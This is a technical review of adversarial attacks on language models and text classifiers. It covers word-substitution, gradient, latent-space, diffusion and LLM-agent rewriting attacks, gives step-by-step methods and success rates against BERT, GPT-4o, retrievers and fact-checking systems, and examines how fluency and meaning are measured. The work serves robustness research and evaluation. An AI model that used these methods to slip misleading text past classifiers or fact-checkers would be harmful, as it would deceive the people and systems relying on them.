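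In the test from the worked example, simply asking Qwen to swap two words produced text that was much more grammatical than ATO-Direct's and, by xCOMET, just as hard to translate. Human raters scored the translations of ATO-Direct's text lower, 3.5 against 3.9, which suggests a stronger attack, but the uncertainty on each rating is about 0.3.

It is also easy to make text difficult if its quality doesn't matter. When Kalikman and colleagues replaced random words with common ones, xCOMET scores fell to about 0.75, well below the 0.82 that ATO-TwoPhase reached on the same languages and systems. It is harder to make text difficult without turning it into nonsense, and judging by the human ratings, ATO-TwoPhase only partly succeeded. No one rated the grammar of the randomly altered sentences, so we can't tell how much more grammatical the optimised ones are.

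### Is the cost a sign of weak search?

There is a good argument that an attack can be strong without sacrificing grammaticality. TreeLSTM, the most accurate of the classifiers that Zhao, Dua and Singh attacked, was right on 89% of ordinary test pairs. It therefore got about one pair in nine wrong, and people wrote all of those sentences. Any model that makes mistakes on ordinary text has fluent adversarial examples, and an attack that returns gibberish has failed to find them.

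Research on images distinguishes between on-manifold and off-manifold adversarial examples, where the manifold is the region in which real data lies. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) traces this distinction to Stutz, Hein and Schiele in 2019. An on-manifold example is the kind of input that could occur naturally, found by deliberately searching for one the model gets wrong, while an off-manifold example would never occur naturally.

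Several comparisons between attacks support the argument. Against one English-to-French system, *TransFool* succeeded on 69% of sentences and its output had a perplexity of 182, while a simpler attack that swaps words for their neighbours succeeded on 37% with a perplexity of 390. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021) found that a local search generally succeeded more often than a greedy one, though it used a few more queries, and in most settings produced better text than competing attacks. In *Contextualized Perturbation for Textual Adversarial Attack* (2020), the attack CLARE beat the success rate of its strongest competitor by more than five percentage points while changing fewer words.

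CLARE's evaluation is also a good model for studying the question, because it varies the thresholds for candidate words and plots success against perplexity for each attack. CLARE's curve was better than its rivals', but within a single attack, more success still went with higher perplexity. *Generating Adversarial Examples in Chinese Texts Using Sentence-Pieces* (2020) shows only the effect on success. It found that a longer list of candidate words made the attack succeed more often, and called the harm to fluency "intuitive". Xu, Zhong and colleagues instead tuned every attack to the same success rate and then compared the texts.

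The weakness in the sceptic's argument is that a misclassified sentence from elsewhere in the test set is no use to an attacker who has to disguise a particular message. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) analyses this mathematically for linear classifiers, counting only attacks that leave the input's true label unchanged. The error rate equals the ordinary test error when the attacker can hardly move the input, and rises to 100% as the permitted distance grows without limit. With no limit on distance, the attacker can always reach one of the model's ordinary mistakes, but there may be none close to the original input. An attack can therefore easily be both strong and fluent unless it also has to keep the meaning.

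The number of mistakes an attack can reach probably differs between kinds of model. *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2024) perturbed the input vectors of several models and measured how far the results strayed from the directions in which real data varies. Adversaries for BERT and RoBERTa stayed closer to those directions than adversaries for image models or LLaMA-type language models. This may explain why training on adversaries doesn't harm BERT's accuracy on ordinary text, but lowered an image classifier's accuracy by about 8%. The finding is only mildly encouraging for anyone seeking fluent adversaries against BERT, because a vector can lie in a typical direction without corresponding to any sentence.

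The loss of grammaticality can also be small. *SentAttack* (2026) adds text to documents to fool search systems that compare vectors. A model that estimates whether one passage could follow another scored the attack's texts lower in the harder settings, but still close to natural text. Because that model checks coherence between passages, its scores are only weak evidence about grammar.

### What a better language model would fix

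A better language model clearly helps if the generator writes poorly. It also helps with long searches, but only if more of its latent space decodes to good sentences.

A better judge of English helps less against a search that exploits the judge's loss. Qwen 2.5-72B is a far stronger judge than anything available to the attacks of 2018, yet ATO-TwoPhase still found sentences that Qwen rated well and people rated badly. A better judge can also weaken the attack by enforcing the rules more strictly. When Sadrizadeh and colleagues fine-tuned *TransFool*'s language model on text like the sentences under attack, perplexity fell from 177 to 152 and the success rate fell from 69% to 61%, so some of the earlier successes evidently depended on the original model being less strict.

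A better language model can't help an attacker find fluent text that fools the target if no such text exists. The target may also improve, since its developers can use the same language models, and that would leave the attacker fewer mistakes to find.

Word substitutions can introduce grammatical errors even when people choose them. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) had people try to fool a sentiment classifier by replacing words in reviews, then ran a grammar checker on the results. The human edits increased the number of errors in 34.7% of the texts, compared with 22.4% for the most careful automatic attack. These people presumably knew how to write grammatically, but they could only replace words. Someone free to rewrite the whole sentence might have avoided many of those errors.

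## How are grammaticality and meaning checked?

An attack can produce thousands of candidate texts, but people can read only a small sample, so researchers rely mostly on automatic measures. Each measure misses certain faults. A good test case is a film review that called its subject "hardly memorable". TextFooler changed this to "just memorable", and the target model's prediction changed from negative to positive.

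### Four automatic measures

Perplexity detects word salad, but it doesn't measure whether a rewrite keeps the meaning of the original text. "The acting is superb" scores well as a rewrite of "The acting is terrible". Perplexity also penalizes rare words, so "The ichthyologist dissected a coelacanth" scores badly even though it is correct English.

Checking word frequency takes less work. Synonym attacks often replace a common word with a rare one, as when *LBA* changed "prompt" to "expeditious" in praise of a restaurant's service. A check for lower average frequency would flag that swap, although "expeditious service" is correct. It would pass the change from "hardly" to "just", because "just" is the more common word.

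Grammar checkers look for broken rules. Morris and colleagues ran LanguageTool, an open-source proofreader with thousands of hand-written rules, on 3,115 texts from TextFooler and from Alzantot and colleagues' attack. It found 328 errors like "can't compares", up from 25 in the original texts, and 294 cases of "a" before a plural, up from 20. But TextFooler also changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", which looks odd but breaks no rule. Checkers can also flag correct text, especially when a dataset is all lowercase.

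Sentence-embedding similarity compares the adversarial text with the original. An encoder turns both texts into vectors, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them. This catches a change of subject, but changing one word in a long text may barely move the vector, even if the word matters a lot to a reader. *LBA* changed "top notch" to "top buttocks" in a restaurant review of about 50 words and presents the result as an example of superior similarity and fluency. A strict threshold can also reject text that keeps the original meaning. It would probably reject "Save your money" as a rewrite of "This film isn't worth seeing".

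Many attacks also try to control meaning when they choose each new word. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang (2022) examined four common ways of doing this and found that a large share of the substitutes were ungrammatical or changed the meaning. Methods that use WordNet, a database of synonyms, ignore which sense a word has in the sentence, so they may replace "bank" in a sentence about lending with a synonym for a river bank. Masked language models choose words that fit the context, but *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) points out that such words may not preserve the meaning. For example, "terrible" and "superb" both fit "The acting is ___".

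### Setting the thresholds by human judgement

Morris and colleagues wanted to know how well attacks do when the automatic checks agree with people. They took 100 successful adversarial texts for each combination of attack and dataset, and had ten Amazon Mechanical Turk workers compare each one with its original. The workers rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Texts from TextFooler averaged 3.28 and texts from Alzantot and colleagues' attack averaged 2.70, both well below 4, the score for "agree".

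Earlier studies often asked how "similar" two texts were, but people tend to call two sentences similar if they share most of their words, even when the meanings differ. "Hardly memorable" and "just memorable" could therefore be rated as similar. Even with a clear question, only about five of the ten workers, on average, chose the most popular of the five answers.

Further surveys showed how high the similarity scores had to be before people agreed that the meaning survived. For single words the answer was a cosine of 0.9, where TextFooler had accepted 0.5. For whole passages it was 0.98. Morris and colleagues built these thresholds into TextFooler, added LanguageTool, and attacked BERT again. The last two columns show what happened when they removed one of the new rules:

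| Dataset | TextFooler's success | With all the new rules | Without the grammar check | Without the word threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 15.0% | 87.1% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 5.8% | 74.6% |
| Film-review sentences | 86.6% | 10.6% | 11.6% | 52.9% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | 9.0% | 69.8% |
| MNLI (also entailment) | 95.1% | 14.8% | 15.4% | 82.7% |

The attack success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points. The new texts scored between 3.94 and 4.18 for meaning on the three review datasets. They were also harder to spot, as people correctly told real sentences from altered ones 58.8% of the time, down from 69.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

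The grammar check barely reduced the attack's success rate, while the word threshold prevented most of the successful attacks. Without that threshold, the attack succeeded 53% to 87% of the time, even though every text had to satisfy LanguageTool. So for word substitution, having to preserve meaning limits the attack much more than having to pass a grammar checker.

The share of texts with a valid adversary may be higher than 5% to 15%, because strict thresholds reject good rewrites along with bad ones and this attack can only swap words. But more searching under the same rules helps very little. Alzantot and colleagues' search method raised success on film-review sentences from 10.6% to 12.0%, using more than 160 times as many queries. It also beat TextFooler's search under TextFooler's own looser rules, by 95.0% to 91.1%, so TextFooler's reputation as the stronger attack came from accepting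 worse substitutes.

### What 378 readers noticed

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) found only six earlier papers in which people judged both the labels and the naturalness of adversarial texts. Five of those used fewer than ten people. Their own study tested nine word-based attacks with 378 adults and more than 3,000 texts of up to 50 words, all from film and service reviews.

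Each participant first read five altered texts mixed with five unrelated originals, and answered these questions about each:

- Is the sentiment positive or negative?
- Does the text respect grammar rules?
- How clear is the meaning, from 1 to 4?
- Did a person write it, or has a computer altered it? If a computer, which words?

Participants then saw four more altered texts, were told how many words had changed in each, and had to pick them out. Finally they compared those four with the originals, and judged whether the attack had added grammar errors and kept the meaning. Results for four of the attacks:

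| Texts | Correct label | Judged computer-altered | Grammar errors added | Meaning kept (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 88.8% | 21.4% | – | – |
| All nine attacks | 71.9% | 60.3% | 40.6% | 2.11 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 50.5% | 2.47 |
| Faster version of Alzantot and colleagues' attack | 84.2% | 46.5% | 34.5% | 2.67 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 71.1% | 63.9% | 55.4% | 2.07 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 16.4% | 1.70 |

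CLARE, which had the best trade-off between success and perplexity in its own evaluation, added the fewest grammar errors of the nine attacks. But its texts preserved meaning so poorly that people labeled them correctly only slightly more often than a coin toss would. Half of TextFooler's texts had grammar errors, but people labeled its texts almost as reliably as the originals. A study that measured only grammar would therefore rank these two attacks in the opposite order from one that measured only labels.

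Readers found 45% of the changed words in texts they thought a computer had altered, and 52% when they knew how many to look for. They suspected 87% of the texts with the least clear meaning and 26% of those with the clearest.

Some of these figures make the attacks look worse than they are. People gave the wrong label to 28% of the altered texts but also to 11% of the originals, so the attacks account for about 17 percentage points. Dyrmishi and colleagues also spread the texts evenly over different amounts of change, up to 40% of the words, so heavily altered texts were probably overrepresented. That would raise suspicion and lower clarity, though the amount of change made no difference to the labels. Unlike ordinary readers, the participants knew they were looking for altered text.

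LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7% of the altered texts, while people reported new errors in 40.6%. The zero error rate that Morris and colleagues report for their stricter attack therefore means only that LanguageTool detected no errors.

### A language model as the judge

A language model can compare two sentences as a whole, so it might catch what a cosine misses. Zinkovich and colleagues used one to decide which of their rewritten image queries were valid paraphrases, and tested it on 310 pairs that they had labelled by hand. Precision is the share of accepted pairs that are valid, recall is the share of valid pairs that the judge accepts, and the F-score is their harmonic mean. The results for Qwen3-32B, the better of the two models they tried:

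| Setting | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple yes-or-no question | 0.480 | 0.964 | 0.641 |
| Five-point scale with ten examples; only a 5 passes | 0.530 | 0.946 | 0.680 |
| The same, plus two filters | 0.671 | 0.847 | 0.749 |

One filter rejects any rewrite that changes the capitalisation or final punctuation, so some of the improvement reflects formatting rather than meaning. The other requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.825, to catch rewrites that read like riddles. For example, PAIR had turned "the youngest person" into a long description of the person nearest the start of a line arranged in order of birth. Zinkovich and colleagues list this as an example of wordiness that language models accept, but it also reverses the meaning, because the first person in order of birth is the oldest.

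The reported figures are consistent with a sample of 111 valid and 199 invalid pairs. The best setting accepts 94 valid pairs and 46 invalid ones, a precision of 0.671 (94/140). If an attack had 40 reported successes in 100 attempts and the same precision applied, about 27 would be valid. The judge would also have rejected about five other valid ones.

But the same precision need not apply. The judge accepts 85% of valid pairs and 23% of invalid ones, so if a share v of the texts is valid,

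precision = 0.847 · v / (0.847 · v + 0.231 · (1 − v))

| Share of texts that are valid | Precision | Genuine successes out of 40 reported |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29% | 12 |
| 36% (the 310 pairs) | 67% | 27 |
| 50% | 79% | 31 |
| 80% | 94% | 37 |

Every row uses the same two error rates for the judge. Even so, the measured success rate is trustworthy for an attack that mostly writes good paraphrases and inflated for one that mostly writes bad paraphrases. In practice, the error rates may also differ between attacks, since some kinds of mistake are easier to catch.

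The 310 pairs came from several attacks, and 60 were included because the rewrite was more than twice as long as the original, so they are not a random sample of any attack's output. The researchers labelled the pairs themselves and chose the 0.825 threshold on the same pairs, so the judge may do somewhat worse on new ones.

SPARTA's evaluation also gives bad texts many chances, since it picks the most damaging accepted one of up to 100 sentences per query. If ten of those sentences are invalid and the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

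1 − (1 − 0.231)^10 ≈ 93%

Rewrites of the same query resemble each other, so the true chance is lower. But a rewrite that describes a different object often lowers the score a lot, because the target correctly marks that other object. An invalid rewrite that passes the judge may therefore well be the one the evaluation keeps.

*Double Perturbation* (2021) gives evidence that attacks select for changed meaning in this way. People labelled the sentiment of texts before and after a synonym swap. The sentiment stayed the same for 85% of ordinary texts, but for only 71% of nearby texts that the attack had picked because the swap changed the model's answer.

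### GPT-4o as a reader

*LBA* uses GPT-4o in a different way. GPT-4o reads the adversarial text without the original, as an ordinary reader would. The consistency rate is the share of texts to which it still gives the correct label of the original, and the "fully understood rate" is the share whose content it reports understanding completely. For *LBA*'s attacks on BERT:

| Dataset | GPT-4o's accuracy on originals | Consistency rate | Fully understood |
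|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 91.5% | 66.2% | 38.0% |
| News | 89.4% | 87.4% | 15.5% |
| Yelp reviews | 98.4% | 94.7% | 32.4% |
| IMDB film reviews | 93.3% | 91.9% | 68.0% |

These were the best results of the five hard-label attacks compared, but GPT-4o fully understood fewer than one in six of the news texts. The texts kept their original labels much more often, except for short film-review sentences, which have few other words to make up for a bad substitute.

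When GPT-4o gives a different label, either the meaning has changed or GPT-4o has also misclassified the text. The second explanation is quite possible, because the same paper reports attacks on GPT-4o that succeed on 71.7% of film-review sentences within 50 queries. If GPT-4o judged the successful attacks on itself, the consistency rate would be zero even if every text were valid, because an attack succeeds only if it changes GPT-4o's label.

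Ten volunteers got similar results, choosing the correct label for 70.4% of *LBA*'s film-review sentences and 90.6% of its IMDB reviews. The paper doesn't report how the same volunteers scored on the original texts, so it's unclear how many of their mistakes the attack caused.

### Optimising the measure that does the grading

*LBA*'s search selects for high embedding similarity, few changed words, no extra LanguageTool errors and low GPT-2 perplexity. The paper's main results compare attacks on the same four measures. A search that tries many candidates will find some that score well because of errors in the measures, and evaluating them with the same measures can't reveal those errors.

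The GPT-4o test provides an outside check, because the search never used GPT-4o's judgement. Here are *LBA* and an older attack, TextHoaxer, on film-review sentences with 50 queries each:

| Measure | *LBA* | TextHoaxer | Used in *LBA*'s search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 209 | 304 | Yes |
| Words changed | 14.0% | 21.6% | Yes |
| Consistency rate | 66.2% | 66.1% | No |
| Fully understood | 38.0% | 34.5% | No |

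*LBA* has a large lead on the measures it optimised but hardly any on labels. It does better on the news texts, with a consistency rate of 87.4% against 82.1%, so the improvement is real but smaller than the optimised measures suggest.

Using a better measure in the search doesn't solve this, as the human ratings of ATO-TwoPhase's sentences showed. Researchers need to keep at least one measure out of the search, the filters and the tuning.

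### How much searching did the attacker do?

A success rate also depends on effort. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* shows how misleading a small search can be. The target is a retriever, which ranks passages by their relevance to a query, and the attacker edits an irrelevant passage until it comes first. The edits are crude, such as swapping letters or deleting words, and the text doesn't have to stay readable. One retriever had ordinary training and the other had also trained against such edits:

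| Search | Ordinary retriever | Defended retriever |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 128 steps, 64 candidates per step | 72.2% | 9.3% |
| Up to 512 steps, 256 candidates per step | 99.7% | 78.0% |

Against the defence, the attack rarely succeeds with the small search, but it succeeds more than three times out of four with sixteen times as many candidates. The defence still helps, since it raised the average number of edits in the larger search from 63 to 263 (failed attacks count as 512). Reporting a single success rate for either search size would leave out part of this result.

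Morris and colleagues' attack gained only 1.4 points from a much longer search, probably because its strict rules on meaning left few acceptable changes to find. The retriever attack had no such rules. The benefit of a longer search can therefore depend on what the attacker will accept, so reports of success rates should include both the search budget and the rules.

### What a sound report contains

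The first requirement is a chain of counts. Suppose researchers start with 1,000 texts, the target classifies 860 of them correctly, and the attack changes its answer on 600 of those. Readers then check 200 of the 600, chosen at random, and find that 120 are grammatical and keep their label. The verified success rate is

(600 / 860) × (120 / 200) = 42%

instead of the 70% that the target's answers alone would give. With 200 texts, sampling error is about five points either way.

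Human raters shouldn't know which attack produced a text. The texts they rate should include unmarked originals, because people mislabel some of these too, or suspect they were altered. Raters should answer separate questions about label, grammar and meaning, and the report should give the exact wording of each question.

If a language model judges grammaticality and meaning, the report should give the judge's precision and recall on a random sample of each attack's output, labeled by people who didn't design the attack. It should also name the exact model and prompt. The judge should come from a different model family than the target, in the hope that the two don't make the same mistakes.

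The report should list every measure that the search or its filters used, and include results on one they didn't use. It should plot success against the number of queries and apply the same quality rules to every attack. Attacks that save many candidates need an extra check on the texts the evaluation selects, because those are the most likely to have exploited the judge.

Finally, it should show complete examples chosen at random. Morris and colleagues print ten attempts chosen this way, including failures, and "just memorable" is one of them.

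## How does latent search compare with editing words or rewriting by a language model?

An attacker can produce candidate texts without building an autoencoder, by swapping words for synonyms, using gradients to choose new words, or having a language model rewrite the whole sentence. Published comparisons seldom use the same target and the same number of queries for every method, so results from different papers aren't directly comparable.

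### Swapping one word at a time

TextFooler, the synonym attack by Jin and colleagues, needs the target's confidence score with each answer. It works like this:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how far the target's confidence in the correct label falls. Rank the words by this effect, leaving out function words such as "the" and "when".
2. For the highest-ranked word, take up to 50 of its nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors built for finding synonyms, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.
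3. Drop candidates with a different part of speech, and any that lower the similarity of the whole text too far.
4. Try the rest on the target. If any of them changes the answer, return the version closest to the original. If none does, keep the swap that lowers the target's confidence most and move to the next word.

The attack averages 166 queries against BERT. On a twenty-word review, step 1 uses about 20 of them, and most of the rest are used to test candidates. The attack needs no training, but it can only change individual words, so it can turn "The plot is slow" into "The plot is sluggish" but not into "Nothing happens for an hour".

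Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, took the substitutes from a masked language model instead, so they fit the surrounding words better. This can be slow because BERT splits rare words into pieces. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* points out that scoring every combination of pieces can greatly enlarge the search. With 50 suggestions per piece, a three-piece word has 125,000 possible replacements. The version in TextAttack, an open-source attack toolkit, comes with a warning that it is "super slow" and a suggestion to try fewer candidates.

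### Fewer queries, and no scores

*LBA*, from July 2026, describes a word-substitution attack that sees only the target's label. It first replaces random words with synonyms until the label changes, then restores as many of the original words as it can. After that it repeatedly proposes a new synonym at one of the changed positions and calculates

strength × quality

for the old and new versions. Strength depends on how often a position was among the changed words in earlier successes. A position with three successes gets e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of a position with one. Quality is a weighted sum of similarity and fluency measures. A better version is more likely to pass, and the attack sends a version to the target only if it passes, so rejected proposals cost no queries.

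These are the results against BERT with the smallest budgets. The last column gives the best of four other attacks that see only labels:

| Texts | Queries allowed | TextFooler's success | *LBA*'s success | Words changed by *LBA* | Words changed by the best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 50 | 13.7% | 90.7% | 14.0% | 21.6% |
| News | 100 | 16.1% | 78.0% | 14.3% | 25.4% |
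| Yelp reviews | 200 | 32.2% | 97.1% | 8.2% | 17.2% |
| IMDB film reviews | 400 | 40.3% | 87.3% | 4.2% | 14.1% |

TextFooler does badly here partly because it uses much of its budget to rank the words. The five label-only attacks all have the same high success rate because they begin with the same random substitutions. The new sampling method improves the text but doesn't raise the success rate.

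Large language models were harder to attack. On Yelp reviews, with 200 queries, the attack succeeded against GPT-4o 50.7% of the time and changed 22.3% of the words, or about 34 words in an average-length review.

The inverter search also needs only labels, but at the distances Zhao, Dua and Singh reported, its simple version would use 1,200 to 2,600 queries. The targets differ, so this is not a fair comparison. Still, a plausible reason for the gap is that the simple inverter search works outward from the original, while *LBA* starts from a text that already fools the target and works back toward the original. The hybrid shrinking search also works back in this way, but in the noise space.

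### A gradient over the choice of words

Continuous optimisation doesn't require a sentence autoencoder. In *On Adversarial Examples for Text Classification by Perturbing Latent Representations*, Sooksatra, Khanal and Rivas (2024) turn a text into its embedding vector, attack the vector with the classifier's gradient, and convert the result back into text. An embedding space built to encode text doesn't guarantee that the perturbed vector corresponds to a grammatical sentence.

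GBDA, the gradient attack in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, optimises a table of numbers with one row per position in the text and one column per token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns each row into probabilities. For a 20-token text and BERT's vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, the table has about 610,000 entries, compared with 100 in the inverter's noise vector.

At the start, every entry is zero except the one for the original token, which is 12 or 15. With BERT's vocabulary, this gives the original token a probability of 84% or 99%. The attack then minimises

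attack loss + λ₁ · language-model loss + λ₂ · (1 − similarity)

using Gumbel-Softmax blends, and finally draws real texts from the optimised probabilities until one fools the target. The similarity measure, BERTScore, matches each original token with the most similar token in the new text.

The blends mix the target's tokens, so the language model must use the same vocabulary as the target. The researchers had to train one for BERT. The attack takes about 20 seconds per text.

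It needs gradients, but they can come from a different model. The researchers optimised texts against their own GPT-2 classifier and then tried samples on BERT, using only BERT's labels. They compared this with three word-substitution attacks on the same BERT classifiers. BAE is another attack that takes its substitutes from a masked language model. Each cell gives BERT's accuracy after the attack, the average number of queries, and the similarity to the original:

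| Attack | News | Yelp reviews | IMDB film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA, via GPT-2 | 8.8% / 107 / 0.69 | 2.6% / 43 / 0.83 | 8.5% / 116 / 0.92 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 10.6% / 213 / 0.63 | 5.1% / 273 / 0.77 | 11.4% / 454 / 0.86 |
| BAE | 13.0% / 419 / 0.75 | 12.0% / 434 / 0.90 | 24.0% / 592 / 0.95 |
| TextFooler | 12.6% / 357 / 0.57 | 6.6% / 743 / 0.74 | 13.6% / 1,134 / 0.86 |

GBDA lowered accuracy most and used the fewest queries, while BAE stayed closest to the original texts. The query counts exclude the computation on GPT-2, which takes 100 steps with 10 samples each. The attacker also needs labelled data to train the GPT-2 classifier.

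Some of GBDA's successes are doubtful. In one example, the premise is that pesticide concentrations should not exceed official values where these are available. GBDA changed the hypothesis from "There is no assigned value" to "There is varying assigned value", and the target model's answer changed from contradiction to entailment. The new answer is defensible because the edit removed the negation. The similarity measure gives common words less weight, which may be why the penalty for replacing "no" was so small.

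### Asking a language model to rewrite

A rewriter can change sentence structure as well as words. Early rewriters needed training. For example, *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model* (2019) used reinforcement learning to train an encoder-decoder to make word-level and character-level changes. Its method, self-critical training, compares the reward for a sampled text with the reward for the text the model would write by default. Later work, such as Roth and colleagues', started from pretrained paraphrasers.

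Modern language models can write adversarial text without further training. In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) used two copies of GPT-4o, one to rewrite a political claim and the other to revise the first one's instructions based on the failed attempts. An attempt counts only if it passes two similarity thresholds, a GPT-4o check that the core assertion is unchanged, and a GPT-4o-mini coherence check. The target returns only "true" or "false", and the attacker gets ten queries.

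The targets were four fact-checking systems, which look for evidence before classifying a claim. Perplexity here is the search company's system, not the measure of fluency. The table shows success rates on a sample of 500 claims:

| Target | Best word-level attack | Rewriting, fixed instructions | Rewriting, revised instructions | The same, after simplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | 3.9% | 20.1% | 30.4% | 10.6% |
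| Verifact | 2.2% | 35.9% | 40.3% | 20.8% |
| Perplexity | 1.2% | 14.6% | 20.0% | 10.4% |
| ClaimBuster | 26.6% | 95.0% | 97.0% | 58.3% |

The word-level attacks were at a disadvantage because they need confidence scores, which these systems don't provide. They had to use a stand-in RoBERTa classifier, while the rewriter queried the real target. ClaimBuster's result also needs a caveat, because it is an older system that matches keywords and the researchers counted "not enough information" as a wrong answer.

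The successful rewrites had an average perplexity between 73 and 111, compared with 207 for the original claims. They were therefore more predictable than the originals, whereas word swaps usually make text less predictable. They were also harder to read and 28% to 54% longer. The last column of the table shows a defence that exploits this, in which another GPT-4o simplifies each claim before it reaches the target.

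It is less certain that the rewrites kept the original meaning, because they often added "might", "reportedly", "some" and "potentially". A false claim that a senator took a bribe can become true if "reportedly" is added. About 85% of the claims in the dataset were false, so an attacker would often benefit from such hedging. The automatic checks should catch some of these changes, but they used GPT-4o to judge rewrites that GPT-4o had also produced. Bethany and colleagues set the thresholds for these checks using human ratings of 200 other pairs, and left human evaluation of the attacks themselves to future work.

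### Adding whole sentences to fool a search system

Search systems known as dense retrievers turn queries and documents into vectors and return the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. *SentAttack*, from July 2026, describes a way to push an irrelevant document into the results. The attacker sees only a ranked list of ten documents and proceeds as follows:

1. Submit queries, feed the returned documents back in as new queries, and train a copy of the retriever on the rankings.
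2. Collect documents related to the chosen query, group them by their vectors in the copy, and pick the five most central.
3. Join each of these to the document being promoted, which gives five candidates.
4. Replace influential words with synonyms, using the copy's gradient.

The last step minimises

0.4 · (squared distance to the central document's vector) + 0.6 · (1 − cosine similarity to the query)

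so it uses a continuous space to score the text but not to write it.

The table shows how often a promoted document reached the top ten. MCARA is an earlier attack on dense retrievers, and the middle columns show what happens with only half of the new method:

| Original rank | MCARA | Joining only | Synonyms only | Full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101–200 | 43.5% | 27.4% | 47.2% | 55.4% |
| 201–1,000 | 28.1% | 15.8% | 32.8% | 51.9% |
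| Beyond 1,000 | 24.4% | 4.5% | 15.6% | 34.9% |

For documents beyond rank 1,000, synonyms alone rarely worked. The extra text gave the gradient a better place to start.

On a random mixture of the three groups, the full attack succeeded 36.1% of the time, which is puzzling because its average across the three groups is 47.4%. MCARA's rate on the mixture, 32.0%, is exactly its average. If the mixture is more typical, the full attack leads MCARA by about four percentage points rather than ten or more.

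*SentAttack* doesn't require the changes to be inconspicuous or the document to keep its original content, so its task is easier than the usual ones for latent search. A document that now contains a passage about the query is also partly relevant, so retrieving it isn't entirely a mistake. The attack was less effective against a second model, which reads the query and document together. That model gave successful documents from the easiest group an average rank of 63.5 out of 100.

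The attack also weakens as the required similarity of synonyms rises. When the researchers raised it from 0.80 to 0.90, the share of promoted passages reaching the top 1,000 fell from 64.7% to 38.4%.

### Diffusion models as attackers

A diffusion model could combine a trained generator with a continuous space. To train one on text, researchers turn the words into embeddings x₀ and mix in increasing amounts of noise:

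xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

Here ε is Gaussian noise, and aₜ falls from 1 towards 0 as the step number t rises. A network learns to remove the noise, and a final step converts the cleaned vectors into words.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*, trace the use of diffusion models against text classifiers to a 2023 conference paper by Qiu and colleagues. Qiu and colleagues trained an embedding-space diffusion model together with a substitute classifier. One part of the training objective keeps the new text close in meaning to the original, and the other pushes the substitute towards a wrong label. The attacker then tries the text on the real target, hoping it makes the same mistake. Ren and colleagues' VAE attack is similar, but it uses the real target during training instead of a substitute. The abstract of Qiu and colleagues' paper gives no success rate.

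Hardly anyone has followed this up. Of the 50 papers in Alotaibi and Ahmed's June 2026 survey, 18 use diffusion to attack image classifiers and four use it to attack text models. Of those four, only Qiu and colleagues' paper attacks ordinary text classifiers, while the other three attack chat models' safeguards. Alotaibi and Ahmed call the work on text classifiers "essentially uncultivated". A Chinese-language paper, *少查询文本分类模型的黑盒对抗样本攻击* ("Black-box adversarial attacks on text classifiers with few queries"), may be an exception, since it combines changing masks with a diffusion language model.

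The survey describes an image attack that could be adapted to text. A deterministic procedure called DDIM inversion finds the noise that would regenerate a given picture. The attacker then adjusts this noise using a classifier's gradient, and the diffusion model generates a new picture from it. The text version would be the inverter search with a much stronger generator. Systems such as Cosmos and LDLM already have smoother latent spaces than the autoencoders of 2018.

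Another image method adds the classifier's gradient at every denoising step, which pushes the image towards a misclassification as it forms. Alotaibi and Ahmed found no published paper that does this directly for text.

### Is latent search still worth the trouble?

There is a strong case against latent search when queries are scarce. A language model can write a fluent paraphrase straight away, without an autoencoder, generator or inverter, and it can handle much longer texts than the ten-word sentences of the original inverter experiments. With ten yes-or-no answers, a latent search could do little more than try ten random points. Bethany and colleagues similarly chose not to use reinforcement learning because such answers carry no information about direction, and learning from them would take far more queries.

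A language model also gives the attacker direct control over meaning in principle, because the attacker can tell it to keep the negation, names and numbers. An attacker searching a latent space can't control these separately, and even a short step can add "never" to the sentence.

One argument for latent search is that it measures how far the text had to move. Zhao, Dua and Singh used this distance to rank classifiers. For word substitution, the equivalent is the share of words changed, and by that measure GPT-4o was much harder to fool than BERT on Yelp reviews. Counting changed words is of little use when a rewrite changes the whole sentence, but latent distance can still compare two such rewrites, if imperfectly. An evaluator could also measure this distance without a latent search, by encoding the original and a language model's rewrite and comparing the two encodings.

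The better argument for latent search is that, if the target returns a score, the search can use many small improvements to optimise the text, whereas a language model has to infer from a written record which change helped. In the fact-checking experiment, revising the language model's instructions raised the success rate by between 2 and 10 percentage points. Bethany and colleagues estimate that going beyond ten queries would add less than two more percentage points. Zinkovich and colleagues' latent search beat both GBDA and language-model rewriting against most of their targets, but it used 3,200 queries per text.

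The GPT-4o attack cost $0.30 to $0.50 per claim for up to ten attempts, or at least 3 to 5 cents per attempt, so 3,200 attempts would cost roughly $100 to $160 per text, not counting any charge for the target. A fixed decoder would probably be much cheaper to run, though cheaper language models would narrow the difference. A fair test would give both methods the same budget and the same scores, and have people check the results.

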